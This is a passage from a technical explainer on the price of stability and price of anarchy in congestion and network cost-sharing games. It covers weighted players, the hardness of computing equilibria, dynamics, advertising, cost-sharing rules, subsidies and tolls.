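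With k players, the only equilibrium costs k, so the price of stability is k/(1 + ε). That is almost as high as the price of anarchy in the worst cost-sharing games, even though the players here have no better equilibrium to coordinate on. The potential does little to limit the equilibrium's cost, because it is only H(k) there while the cost is k. Adding players doesn't improve the ratio either, since the first link would serve any number of them for the same 1 + ε.

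### Polynomial delays

A polynomial delay can't jump like this at the last user, so its degree limits the loss. If a resource's delay is n^d, its users have a total delay of n^(d+1), and its potential is

1 + 2^d + ... + n^d ≥ n^(d+1) / (d + 1).

The potential alone therefore bounds the price of stability by d + 1, and the same bound holds for any polynomial of degree d with no negative coefficients. Bilò added the equilibrium inequality and lowered the bound from 3 to 2.362 for degree 2, and from 4 to 3.321 for degree 3. Christodoulou and Gairing then studied all degrees and showed that the worst case grows in proportion to d and never exceeds d + 1 (summarised in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2018).

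| Degree | Price of stability, same starting point (upper bound) | Price of stability, any game (upper bound) | Price of anarchy, any game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.577 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.626 | 2.362 | 9.583 |
| 3 | 1.896 | 3.321 | 41.535 |

A designer can gain more by choosing the equilibrium when delays rise more steeply with congestion. When delays are polynomials of degree 3, the total delay in the worst equilibrium can be more than 41 times the optimum, but every game has an equilibrium whose total delay is less than 3.4 times the optimum.

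### Players of unequal weight

This advantage largely disappears when some players bring more traffic than others. In a weighted congestion game, a resource's delay depends on the total weight of its users, and each player's delay contributes to the social cost in proportion to that player's weight.

The potential method still works when delays are linear. Suppose players with weights 1 and 2 arrive one at a time at a resource whose delay equals its total load, and we add up each player's weight times its delay on arrival. If the light player arrives first, the sum is 1 · 1 + 2 · 3 = 7, and if the heavy player arrives first, it is 2 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 7. The order doesn't affect the sum, so it defines a potential. This potential again lies between half the social cost and all of it, so the price of stability is at most 2.

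If the delay is the square of the load, adding a player of weight 1 and then a player of weight 2 gives the sum 1 · 1 + 2 · 9 = 19, while the reverse order gives 2 · 4 + 1 · 9 = 17. Because the sum depends on the order, it no longer defines a potential. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium.

Unequal weights raise the price of anarchy only slightly. *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games* (2023) lists values of 2.618, 9.909 and 47.82 for degrees 1 to 3. For degree d, the value is Φ_d^(d+1), where Φ_d is the positive solution of (x + 1)^d = x^(d+1) and grows roughly like d/ln d. Researchers long knew only that the worst-case price of stability lay between order d and Φ_d^(d+1). Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues proved that it is at least (β_d · Φ_d)^(d+1) for degrees of 9 or more, where β_d is at least 0.38 and approaches 1/2 as d grows.

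Their game for degree 10 shows where the loss comes from. The players form a long line, and each is about 18.4% heavier than the one before. Each player can use either its own resource or the next three resources along the line. Apart from the first three, each resource has a delay proportional to the tenth power of its load. The constants of proportionality are chosen so that a player alone on its own resource adds exactly 1 to the social cost.

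If all players use the next three resources instead, each resource carries the three players before its owner. Together they weigh about 2.16 times as much as the owner. Social cost is load times delay, so it rises with the eleventh power of the load. Each resource therefore adds roughly 4,800 to the social cost instead of 1.

A chain of forced moves leads to this outcome:

1. The first three players' own resources have a fixed delay, which is so long that they leave whatever anyone else does.
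2. All three then use player 4's resource. If player 4 stays, the load there is 3.16 times its own weight.
3. Player 4 does better by moving, whatever the later players do. A later player can crowd one of the next three resources by staying on it, but then it isn't using the ones beyond. At most one of the three can therefore have a load as high as 3.16 times its owner's weight, and at the same relative load each resource is faster than the one before. Even in the worst case, moving gives player 4 only about 89% of the delay it would have by staying.
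4. Player 5 now has three lighter players on its resource and faces the same choice, and so on along the line.

Only one outcome remains, so it is the only equilibrium, even among mixed and correlated ones. As the line gets longer, the cost of the first few players becomes negligible and the price of stability reaches roughly 4,800. If the players had equal weights and the degree were the same, the price of stability could not exceed 11.

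The game needs extreme differences in weight. In a line of 100 players, the heaviest is more than ten million times as heavy as the lightest. For players of more similar weight, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues proved that some approximate equilibrium has a cost at most (d + 3)/2 times the optimum. The tolerance required is a constant when the weights are equal and rises to at most a factor of d + 1 as the weights become more unequal.

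Limiting each player to a single resource reduces the loss, but the price of stability still grows exponentially with the degree. In a second game, each player chooses between their own resource and the next one, and the weights again grow geometrically. The price of stability is at least 7.25 for degree 6, which is above the limit of 7 for equal weights, and at least about 72 for degree 10.

For general weighted games of high degree d, the only known upper bound on the price of stability is the price of anarchy, which is about 120 million for d = 10. The lower bound is smaller by a factor of about 2^(d+1) when d is large, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have closed this gap.

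## Finding the best equilibrium and getting players to it

A low price of stability means that a good equilibrium exists. To benefit from this, a designer has to find one and then get the players to it. Both steps can be difficult, especially in fair cost sharing.

### Deciding whether a cheap equilibrium exists

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a fair cost-sharing game has an equilibrium that costs no more than a given amount. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, meaning one whose number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the game's size, would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known one.

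The proof starts from one of these problems, three-dimensional matching. There are three groups of equal size and a list of permitted triples, each with one member from every group. The question is whether some of these triples together include every member exactly once.

This problem becomes a network in which each member is a player, each triple is a node, and all players have the same destination. Each player has free one-way links to the triples that include it, and each triple has a link to the destination that costs 3.

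The game has an equilibrium at a cost of 1 per player exactly when a matching exists. If one exists, three players can share each of its triples and pay 1 each. This is an equilibrium because a player who left would have to go through an unused triple and pay 3 alone. If no matching exists, any network that connects everyone includes a link with fewer than three users, so it costs more than 1 per player.

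For example, suppose the groups are {A1, A2}, {B1, B2} and {C1, C2}. If the permitted triples include A1–B1–C1 and A2–B2–C2, the cheapest equilibrium costs 6. If the only permitted triples are A1–B1–C1, A1–B2–C2 and A2–B1–C2, any two of them overlap, so the players need all three links and the cost is 9.

In these networks the social optimum is as hard to find as the best equilibrium, so a planner who could compel the players would face the same problem. Among equilibria, the hardness result concerns only the best one. A designer might settle for another equilibrium within the H(k) bound, and could look for it by computing a near-optimal network and then simulating improving moves until none remain. The resulting equilibrium costs at most H(k) times as much as the starting network, but the simulation may take too long.

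### Finding any equilibrium

In congestion games with delays, it can be hard to find any equilibrium at all. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved that this problem is PLS-complete when players have different starting points and destinations.

In a polynomial local search (PLS) problem, every candidate solution has a score, and the task is to find a candidate that no small change improves. In a congestion game, the candidates are the outcomes, the score is Rosenthal's potential, and a small change is one player switching strategies. A solution always exists, but reaching it may take a long search. A polynomial-time method for any PLS-complete problem would give one for every problem in PLS, and nobody has found one.

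Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics (2020) list two cases in which an equilibrium is easier to find. If all players have the same starting point and destination, an efficient algorithm finds one. If each player chooses a single resource, players reach one quickly through improving moves.

Fabrikant and colleagues' algorithm needs only a common starting point, provided that delays never fall as use increases. It replaces each link with parallel copies that have room for one player each. The first copy has a delay of d(1), the second d(2), and so on. If x players cross, they take the x fastest copies, whose delays add up to

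d(1) + d(2) + ... + d(x),

the link's term in Rosenthal's potential. The cheapest way to send all the players through the new network therefore minimises the potential, which makes it an equilibrium. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. For linear delays, the total delay of this equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum, so here a designer can compute an outcome that meets the bound on the price of stability.

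The method fails when there are several starting points, because a flow treats players as interchangeable and might send one player to another's destination. It also fails for fair cost sharing, because the copies of a link with price p would cost p, p/2, p/3 and so on, and the flow would use the cheaper copies without using the first.

The search is larger still if players can react to each other along the way. *Non-Blind Strategies in Timed Network Congestion Games* (Goeminne, Markey and Sankur, 2022) gives an algorithm that computes the best and worst equilibria of such games, but its memory use can grow exponentially with the size of the input.

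### A binary counter made of players

In fair cost sharing, improving moves that start from the optimum always lead to an equilibrium within the H(k) bound. But Anshelevich and colleagues showed that best-response dynamics can take exponentially many steps in these games. They built a network in which the players' moves imitate a binary counter, which runs through every combination of zeros and ones.

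Each bit of the counter has three players: a bit player and two helpers, A and B. Every player has two paths worth considering, labelled 0 and 1. Whenever a player moves to a path, its links become cheaper for anyone who could share them, which can prompt the next move. Suppose a bit is at 0 and all lower bits are at 1. The counter then advances as follows:

1. The bit player switches to its path 1, which is cheaper even if nobody shares it.
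2. Helper A's path 1 has a link in common with the bit player's new path, so A switches to it.
3. A's new path has links in common with the 0 paths of the lower bit players and their B helpers. All of these players switch back to 0.
4. The current bit's helper B switches to its path 1, where it shares another link with the bit player.
5. Helper A returns to its path 0, where it can now share a link with B.

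The lower bits are all at 0 again, and no other player uses their links, so they can repeat their whole count before the next higher bit changes. Each additional bit therefore more than doubles the number of moves. Counting from all zeros to all ones takes 14 moves with two bits and about 6.3 million with 20 bits, even though 20 bits need only about 60 players.

The count begins with every player on path 0, and Anshelevich and colleagues don't show that this starting point is the optimum. They also choose the order of moves to make the process slow. They leave open whether some other order always reaches an equilibrium in polynomially many steps, and whether one can at least quickly find an outcome where no player can cut its cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε.

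If players start at the optimum, the network's cost stays within the H(k) bound even if they keep switching paths for a very long time, because the potential argument also applies to every outcome before they reach equilibrium.

### Starting from an empty network

A designer may not be able to start the players at the optimum, because users often join a network one at a time. *Online Multicast with Egalitarian Cost Sharing* (Charikar, Karloff and colleagues, 2008) studies this process in undirected networks where everyone wants to reach the same node. Each player takes the cheapest path given the paths earlier players chose. After the last arrival, players switch paths whenever that saves them money, until they reach an equilibrium.

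The bad equilibrium of the two-link example can't arise in this way. The first player would pay the full cost of whichever link it chose, so it takes the cheap one, and each later player has even more reason to take that link.

In general, with n players, the network after the first round costs O(log² n) times the optimum, and the final equilibrium costs O(log³ n) times the optimum. Earlier upper bounds grew roughly as √n. Charikar and colleagues also constructed networks in which both ratios to the optimum are Ω(log n).

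To prove the first bound, let s_i be what player i pays on arrival, and let b_i be the total price of the links that i is the first to use. A later player j could travel to i's starting point, at a distance of d(i, j), and follow i's path. Player i paid the full price of its new links, but j would pay at most half. Therefore

s_j ≤ d(i, j) + s_i − b_i/2.

A player who adds expensive links lowers the cost for nearby players who arrive later. The amounts players pay on arrival add up to Rosenthal's potential, which is at most H(n) times the network's cost. Charikar and colleagues used linear programming to find how expensive a network can be if it satisfies both conditions.

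The guarantee is useful only when there are many players. With 1,000 players, the constants in the proof give a bound of 4,960 times the optimum. A simpler argument gives a better bound of 1,000 times, because no player pays more on arrival than the cost of the whole optimal network. With a million players, the proof's bound is about 19,000 times the optimum, compared with a million from the simpler argument.

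Applying the potential argument to the network at the end of the first round gives the second bound, adding one more factor of log n. As Bilò and colleagues point out, any bound on equilibria that players reach from an empty network also bounds the price of stability, but these bounds are weaker than H(n).

The proof doesn't bound how long the second phase takes. Panigrahi (2016), in lecture slides that cover this process, lists finding any equilibrium in polynomial time as an open problem and notes that changes in the potential can be exponentially small. For the case where players may switch paths before everyone has arrived, Charikar and colleagues proved a bound only for moves in random order, and it grows like √n times a power of log n.

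With one-way links, the process can end in an equilibrium that costs far more than the optimum. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, give an example with commuters who can each drive to work at a cost of 1 or share a bus. Suppose there are 100 commuters and the bus costs 2 in total. The first commuter would have to pay for the bus alone, so they drive, and each later commuter faces the same choice and drives too. The total cost is 100, and nobody gains by switching alone. If they all took the bus, each would pay 0.02. That outcome is the optimum and also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1, but players who start from an empty network pay 50 times the optimum.

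If the free links to the bus stop worked both ways, the second commuter could travel through the stop to the first commuter's home and share that car for 1/2. This is why the bound for undirected networks doesn't carry over to directed ones.

### Noisy play

Once players have settled in a bad equilibrium, none of them can gain by being the only one to leave. Suppose 100 players split the cost of a link equally. The link costs 4, and an equally useful link that costs 1 is empty. Each player pays 0.04 and would pay 1 after switching alone. Twenty players would have to switch at a loss before the next one gained by following them.

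Real players sometimes make mistakes or experiment, and Arash Asadpour and Amin Saberi argued that such noise favours some equilibria over others. In a standard model of noisy play, one player at a time, picked at random, reconsiders its choice. It picks each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(−β · cost), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. For two outcomes s and s′ that differ only in player i's choice, the probability of moving from s to s′ divided by the probability of the reverse move is

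e^(−β · [cost_i(s′) − cost_i(s)]) = e^(−β · [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)]),

because the potential changes by the same amount as the mover's cost. In the long run, players therefore spend time in each outcome in proportion to e^(−β · Φ). As mistakes become rarer, they spend nearly all their time where the potential is lowest.

In the example, the potential is about 5.2 if everyone uses the cheap link and about 20.7 if everyone uses the expensive one, so noise makes players more likely to end up on the cheap link. The H(k) bound also applies to any equilibrium of least potential, although such an equilibrium is not always the best one.

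Asadpour and Saberi proposed measuring inefficiency at the equilibria that noise favours. They considered games in which each player places a job on one of several identical machines and the social cost is the largest load. The price of stability of these games is 1. *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria in Load Balancing* (2015) shows that the worst-case ratio for the favoured equilibria is between 7/6 and 4/3, improving on the earlier bounds of 19/18 and 3/2. The loss arises because these equilibria minimise the potential, and therefore the sum of the squared loads, which may not minimise the largest load. In *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, Chung, Ligett and colleagues use a similar approach for machines that can take different amounts of time on the same job.

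How long players take to reach the favoured equilibria depends on the game. Asadpour and Saberi found that noisy play gets there in polynomial time in the games they studied, but Balcan and colleagues proved that it can take exponential time in fair cost sharing. In the example with 100 players, everyone starts on the expensive link, and they can't all move to the cheap one without passing through an outcome with exactly 20 players on it. The first 20 switches raise the potential by about 2.7. If β is 100, a player is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a strategy that is cheaper by 0.01. In the long run, the outcomes with exactly 20 players on the cheap link are then, together, about 10⁹⁷ times less common than the single outcome with everyone on the expensive link.

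Balcan and colleagues proved a more general limit. In some cost-sharing games with n players, players who react only to the costs they observe cannot bring the total cost much below n / log n times the optimum within a polynomial number of steps.

Disturbances can also make outcomes worse. Balcan, Blum and Mansour found that in some potential games, even extremely small fluctuations in the costs can lead players who keep making improving moves to outcomes with a much higher social cost.

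### Advertising a good outcome

A designer can speed up the escape by telling players about a better outcome, but some of them may ignore the advice. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2009), in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, worked out how many have to follow it. In their model:

1. The designer announces an outcome.
2. Each player independently follows the advice with probability α.
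3. The others settle into an equilibrium among themselves while the followers stay put. This may be the worst such equilibrium.
4. The campaign ends, and all players make best responses until they reach an equilibrium of the whole game.

Suppose a designer advertises the cheap link to the 100 players on the link that costs 4. If 30 of them follow the advice, each of the others pays about 0.057 but would pay about 0.032 after switching, so everyone ends up on the cheap link and stays there. If only ten follow, each of the others pays about 0.044 and would pay about 0.091 after switching, so they stay, and the ten return when the advertising ends. Ten followers would have been enough if the expensive link had cost 9, because more expensive equilibria are easier to break up.

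In any fair cost-sharing game, advertising the social optimum leads to an equilibrium whose expected cost is at most of order (log n)/α times the optimum. Suppose m players use a link with price p at the optimum. On average, αm of them follow the advice. Any of the others could take its path in the optimum and share the link with these followers, for an expected cost of at most p/(αm). Summing over players and links gives an expected social cost after step 3 of order 1/α times the optimum. The potential is at most H(n) times this social cost, and it doesn't rise in step 4.

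The expected final cost is at most of order (log n)/α times the cost of whatever outcome the designer advertises, so a good approximation to the optimum is enough. The advertised outcome also doesn't need to be stable. The proof gives a better guarantee for advertising the optimum than for advertising the best equilibrium, because the best equilibrium may cost H(n) times as much.

In other games, a campaign with a small following can achieve nothing. In one such game, each player chooses red or blue and pays 1 for every neighbour who chose the other colour. Everyone choosing red is an equilibrium with no cost. If α is above 1/2 and every player has many neighbours, a campaign for red almost certainly gives each player a red majority among its neighbours, and everyone turns red. If α is below 1/2, the campaign can fail. For example, the players may start in two large groups, one red and one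 blue, with many links inside each group and relatively few between them. Most neighbours of a blue player still choose blue during the campaign, so the blue players who ignored it don't switch, and those who followed it switch back afterwards.

When jobs run on machines of different kinds, advice may not be enough even if nearly every player follows it. Suppose each job takes a tiny time ε on its own machine and 1 on any other, and the social cost is the largest load. If all but two players follow the advice, those two may put their jobs on each other's machines. Neither gains by moving to its own machine, because the other's job is still there and the player would face a load of 1 + ε instead of 1. The largest load is then 1 instead of ε, even though the price of stability is 1.

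Later work relaxed the division of players into followers and others. In one model from Balcan and colleagues, every player repeatedly chooses between the advertised path and its best response, and eventually commits to one. In fair cost sharing, this leads to costs within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games* (2011) finds that reaching a small constant fraction of players is also enough in two other broad classes of games.

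### Indifference at the worst equilibrium

A campaign needs fewer followers if players lose little by leaving the bad equilibrium. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* measures this loss with the stability margin. Without tolls, the margin is the sum of what each player would pay after switching alone to its choice in the optimum, minus the social cost of the equilibrium, all divided by that social cost. A margin of 0 means that all players are indifferent between staying and switching.

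The proof of the 5/2 bound for linear delays shows how the margin limits the loss. Let s be the equilibrium, s* the optimum and S the margin. The players' costs after switching alone add up to (1 + S) · C(s), and for linear delays this total is at most 5/3 · C(s*) + 1/3 · C(s). Therefore

C(s) ≤ (5/3) / (2/3 + S) · C(s*).

| Stability margin | Bound on the ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
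| 0.1 | 2.17 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 |

In the earlier example where two drivers each take the farther road, each has a delay of 4 and would have a delay of 6 after switching, so the margin is 0.5. The ratio of 4/3 is within the limit of 1.43. Bounds of this form come from earlier work, and the 2026 study uses a linear program to compute tighter bounds for some margins and to cover roads with tolls.

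The same program shows why players in the worst games are indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their choice in the social optimum. It maximizes the ratio over games, subject to the condition that no player gains by switching to its choice in the optimum. The study proves that every player's condition limits the ratio, so each condition must hold with equality in a game that attains the maximum.

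The study concludes that such equilibria are probably rare, and that players could avoid them by randomising between equally good choices. This makes the price of anarchy less likely to predict the outcome of congestion games. But a game can still be bad without attaining the maximum. Every player can strictly prefer their current choice by a margin of 0.01, and the bound is still 2.46.

The theorem assumes that costs never fall as use increases, so it doesn't cover fair cost sharing, where players can have a strong incentive to stay in a very bad equilibrium. If 100 players share a link that costs 50 and the alternative costs 1, each pays 0.5 and would pay 1 after switching alone, so the margin is 1. That margin would guarantee an optimal outcome with linear delays, but here the total cost is 50 times the optimum.

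The study doesn't examine the best equilibrium, so it gives no bound on the price of stability and no reason to expect players to stay at a good outcome. In the version of Pigou's network with two drivers, either driver can switch roads in the bad equilibrium without lengthening their own trip, but so can the driver on the wide road in the good equilibrium. If a randomly chosen driver reconsiders at each step and picks the faster road, tossing a coin when the two are equally fast, the drivers spend two thirds of their time in the good equilibrium and one third in the bad one.

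## Changing the rules to lower the price of stability

The price of stability depends on the rules of the game as well as on the network. In the four-player network where a shared path costs 1.12 and the private paths cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the only equilibrium under equal splitting costs 2.083. If player 1 instead pays 0.50 of the 1.12, player 2 pays 0.30, player 3 pays 0.20 and player 4 pays 0.12, each pays less than its private path would cost. Nobody then leaves the shared path, and the price of stability falls from 1.86 to 1. A designer who can only propose an outcome has to accept the loss that the rules impose, but choosing the payment rule or adding tolls or subsidies may remove it.

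### Players who choose their own contributions

The unequal division is an equilibrium of the game that Anshelevich and colleagues studied in 2003. Each player can offer any amount towards any link. The network includes a link if the offers cover its price, and anyone can then use it, even players who offered nothing. In the four-player network, a player who lowers its offer loses the shared path, because the offers then total less than 1.12.

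If each player wants to connect one node to a common source, the players pay for the cheapest network in some equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. The proof works through the cheapest tree from its far ends towards the source. At each link, the players who need it offer as much as they can without making a detour cheaper for themselves. If these offers fell short of the link's price, a set of these detours would reconnect everyone for less than the link costs, and the tree would not be the cheapest. The result also holds for one-way links.

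Without a common source, there may be no pure equilibrium. Suppose four links that cost 1 each form a square, and two players each want to connect a different pair of opposite corners. Buying all four links is not an equilibrium, because a player could stop paying for one. With three links, each player needs the middle link and a different outer link, which it must pay for alone. At least one player must also contribute to the middle link, so it pays more than 1. That player could instead buy only the fourth link for 1 and connect its corners using the other player's outer link.

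On the same square, equal splitting makes the cheapest network an equilibrium. Each player pays 1 for its outer link and 1/2 for the middle one, and the detour would also cost 1 + 1/2, so no player gains by switching.

In general, the best equilibrium with free offers can cost nearly k times the optimum, where k is the number of players, and deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. However, if players ignore any change that would cut their costs by a factor of 3 or less, they can always agree on how to pay for the optimal network. Equal splitting, which Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) studied next, guarantees a pure equilibrium and a price of stability of at most H(k), but it requires someone to enforce the shares.

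### Rules for splitting the price of a link

In *Designing Network Protocols for Good Equilibria*, Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant (2010) looked for the payment rules that produce the best equilibria. They required that the users of a link together pay exactly its price, that their shares depend only on who uses that link, and that every game has a pure equilibrium.

Under these conditions, changing the rule can do little to improve the worst equilibrium when links are one-way. In the earlier example with 100 commuters, the rule only affects how several passengers split the price of the bus. Anyone who took it alone would pay the full price of 2, compared with 1 for driving. Everyone driving is therefore an equilibrium under any such rule, and it costs 50 times the optimum.

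The choice of rule can still affect the best equilibrium, but Chen and colleagues proved that equal splitting is optimal for directed networks. The reason is easiest to see for a rule that never lowers a user's share when another user leaves. Suppose k players can share a path that costs slightly more than 1. When all of them use it, somebody pays more than 1/k, so we give that player a private path that costs 1/k. When the other k − 1 use it, somebody pays more than 1/(k − 1), so we give that player a private path that costs 1/(k − 1), and so on. The only equilibrium has everyone on private paths, and the ratio again approaches H(k). This argument assumes that the designer fixes the rule before seeing the network. A designer who knew the private paths in advance could set shares that keep everyone on the common path.

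A priority rule ranks the players in advance and makes the highest-ranked user of each link pay the link's full cost. Chen and colleagues showed that simple priority rules are essentially optimal for undirected networks when judged by the worst equilibrium.

To see why this helps, suppose all players have the same destination. A player could travel to the starting point of anyone ranked higher and then follow that player's path for free. At an equilibrium, it therefore pays at most the distance between them. Now take any m players who each pay at least x. Every two of them are at least x apart, so a closed walk that visits them all has a length of at least m · x. Walking around the optimal network takes at most twice its cost, so x is at most 2 · C(optimum)/m. The m-th largest payment is therefore at most this much, and adding up the payments gives

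C(equilibrium) ≤ 2 · H(k) · C(optimum).

With 1,000 players, every equilibrium under a priority rule costs at most about 15 times the optimum, while the worst under equal splitting can cost 1,000 times as much as the optimum. But a designer has almost no choice of equilibrium under a priority rule. Each player's cost depends only on the players ranked higher, so there is only one equilibrium, apart from ties. In some networks, that equilibrium costs on the order of log k times the optimum, whereas Li's bound on the best equilibrium under equal splitting grows more slowly.

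A designer who knows the network can choose a better ranking by always adding the player closest to the destination or to someone already on the list. The payments then add up to at most the length of the shortest tree of direct connections, which is at most twice the optimum. In *Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games*, Christodoulou, Gkatzelis and colleagues also let the designer charge the users of a link more than its price. The resulting price of anarchy is 2 + ε for links with bulk discounts when all players share a starting point and destination and the one-way links form no cycles.

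### Subsidies

A subsidy can also keep players in the optimal network. If an outsider pays 0.12 towards the shared path in the four-player network, the players split the remaining 1 and pay 0.25 each. Player 4 no longer gains by leaving, so the subsidy avoids an extra cost of 0.963. With k players and a shared path that costs 1 + ε, a subsidy of ε is enough, even though the price of stability without it is close to H(k). The subsidy doesn't eliminate the bad equilibrium, since a player who moved alone from a private path to the shared one would still pay 1.

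Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues (2011) studied subsidies in undirected broadcast games, where every node except the source has a player. In *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies*, they proved that subsidies worth 1/e (about 37%) of the cheapest network's cost are always enough to make that network an equilibrium, and that some networks need this much.

For example, suppose four players live along a chain of four links that leads to the source. Each link costs 1, and the farthest player also has a direct link to the source that costs 1.01. The chain is the cheapest network, but the farthest player's share of its cost is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.083, and that player will stay only if this falls by 1.073. Subsidising the first link is most effective because only the farthest player uses it. Paying for all of it saves that player 1. The second link has two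 users, so saving the remaining 0.073 takes a further 0.147. The total subsidy is 1.147, or about 29% of the chain's cost.

In a chain of n links, the outsider has to pay for roughly the first n/e, because the farthest player's shares of the remaining links then add up to about 1. The 37% is this fraction, 1/e. An outsider who must pay for each link either fully or not at all needs more money. In the four-player chain, the outsider must then pay for two links, or half the network, and Augustine and colleagues found networks that require 61%.

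Making the exact optimum stable may not be worth the subsidy. Without one, the chain already has an equilibrium that costs only 4.01, in which the two farthest players share the direct link and the other two use the near half of the chain.

For a given target network, linear programming finds the smallest subsidy that makes it an equilibrium in polynomial time, because the condition that no player gains by switching is linear in the subsidies. Finding the best network to support on a fixed budget is NP-hard. Even with a budget of zero, it is NP-hard to decide whether a broadcast game has a price of stability of 1. A cheapest tree is easy to find, but there may be many, and only some may be equilibria.

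The proof uses a version of bin packing in which items of different sizes must fill a set of bins exactly. Each item becomes a group of players, and each bin becomes a path to the source. The player at the far end of a path leaves it unless enough other players pass through, so a cheapest tree is stable only if the groups fill every bin. Augustine and colleagues also proved that it is NP-hard even to estimate the ratio for such a game to within about 0.17%.

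### Tolls that make the optimum stable

When sharing causes delay, a designer can charge tolls. On Pigou's narrow road, a toll equal to the road's current delay makes each driver pay for the delay they impose on others. When half the drivers use each road, the narrow road has a half-hour delay and a toll worth another half hour, which together match the other road's one-hour delay. This split is the social optimum, and the toll makes it the equilibrium.

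With finitely many players, let d(n) be the delay of a resource with n users. The corresponding toll is

(n − 1) · (d(n) − d(n − 1)),

the extra delay that one user causes the other n − 1. A user's delay plus toll is then n · d(n) − (n − 1) · d(n − 1), which is exactly what that user adds to the total delay. If a player at the optimum could gain by switching, the switch would also lower the total delay, which is impossible. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium. The price of stability is 1 if social cost counts only delay and treats tolls as transfers.

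Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021) proved in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* that these marginal-cost tolls are, up to rescaling, the only ones with this property among tolls that depend only on the resource's own delay function. To see why, suppose all but one of the players must use a certain resource, and the last player can choose between that resource and an alternative. If the toll is above the marginal-cost level, the last player will switch to some alternatives that increase the total delay. If the toll is below that level, the last player will sometimes stay when switching would reduce the total delay.

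The same tolls can stabilise a bad outcome. Suppose two drivers live next to different roads, each with a delay equal to its number of users, and reaching the other road takes an extra 2. If each driver uses the nearer road, each has a delay of 1. If each uses the farther road, each has a delay of 3. Without tolls, either driver would then return to the nearer road and share it for a delay of 2. With marginal-cost tolls, sharing also costs a toll of 1, which brings the total to 3, so returning no longer helps. The total delay is 6 in this equilibrium and 2 at the optimum.

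### Improving the worst equilibrium can worsen the best

Chandan and colleagues also considered the tolls that minimise the price of anarchy. Under these tolls, the price of stability rises to equal the price of anarchy.

| Tolls | Linear delays: price of stability | Linear delays: price of anarchy | Quadratic delays: price of stability | Quadratic delays: price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
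| None | 1.577 | 2.5 | 2.362 | 9.583 |
| Lowest price of anarchy | 2.012 | 2.012 | 5.101 | 5.101 |
| Marginal-cost | 1 | 3 | 1 | 13 |

In the worst game under the tolls in the second row, every player can use one common resource or an alternative. Some players should use the alternative, but the tolls don't give them enough reason to, so everyone uses the common resource in the only equilibrium. Designers can also choose tolls between these extremes, and for both kinds of delay some tolls lower both ratios compared with no tolls.

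The price of anarchy may deserve less weight in this choice because the worst equilibria are fragile. In the two-road example, both drivers are indifferent between staying and returning. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* shows that such indifference is typical of worst cases under tolls.

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) had found the same conflict in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, which studies systems whose designer programs the players. The agents could be drones monitoring a wildfire. Each agent picks one resource from its own list, and the group's payoff is the total value of the resources that at least one agent covers. When j agents cover a resource of value v, each gets a reward of v · f(j). The designer sets f(1) to 1 and chooses the other values of f without knowing which resources the agents will face.

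Suppose agent 1 can cover A or B, which are worth 1 each, and agent 2 can cover A or a worthless resource C. If f(2) is 0, agent 1 on A and agent 2 on C is an equilibrium, although agent 1 on B and agent 2 on A would yield twice the value. If f(2) is 0.4, agent 2 joins agent 1 on A. Agent 1's reward there falls to 0.4, so it moves to B, and the agents reach the optimum.

But rewarding agents for sharing can draw too many of them to the same resource. Suppose two agents can both cover a resource worth 1, and each has another resource of its own worth 0.39. With f(2) = 0.4, both cover the common resource, for a total of 1. The optimum is 1.39, so the price of stability is 1.39, whereas it would be 1 with f(2) = 0.

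Ramaswamy and colleagues worked out the exact trade-off for rules in which f never rises with the number of agents. The table shows this trade-off when any number of agents can share a resource.

| Price of anarchy the designer will accept | Lowest possible price of stability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.582 | 1.582 |

The last row gives the lowest price of anarchy that any such rule can achieve, e/(e − 1). For most of the reduction from 2, the price of stability rises by as much as the price of anarchy falls, but over the last 0.018 it rises by about ten times as much.

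More information lets the agents avoid the trade-off. In the example with A, B and C, agent 2 can't cover B, but it could take over A and free agent 1 to do so. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent know the value of the best uncovered resource that such a chain of replacements could reach. If that resource is worth more than anything the agent could cover without sharing, the agent is rewarded even when it shares a resource. Otherwise, it is rewarded only when it covers a resource alone. This rule achieves both a price of stability of 1 and a price of anarchy of 1.582.

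*The Pareto Frontier of Inefficiency in Mechanism Design* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and Lazos, 2018) traces the conflict to how a buyer pays for work. The players are n machines that declare how long they need for each task, and the social cost is the time until the last machine finishes. Each task goes to the machine that declares the shortest time. A first-price mechanism pays that machine its own declaration, while a second-price mechanism pays it the next-lowest declaration.

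Suppose three machines have three tasks. Machine 1 needs 0.99 hours for each task, and the others need 1 hour. Under the first-price mechanism, machine 1 can profitably undercut the others on every task, so it does all three and takes 2.97 hours. If each machine did one task, they would finish in 1 hour. In general, each task goes to its fastest machine at every equilibrium, and with n machines the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both n in the worst case.

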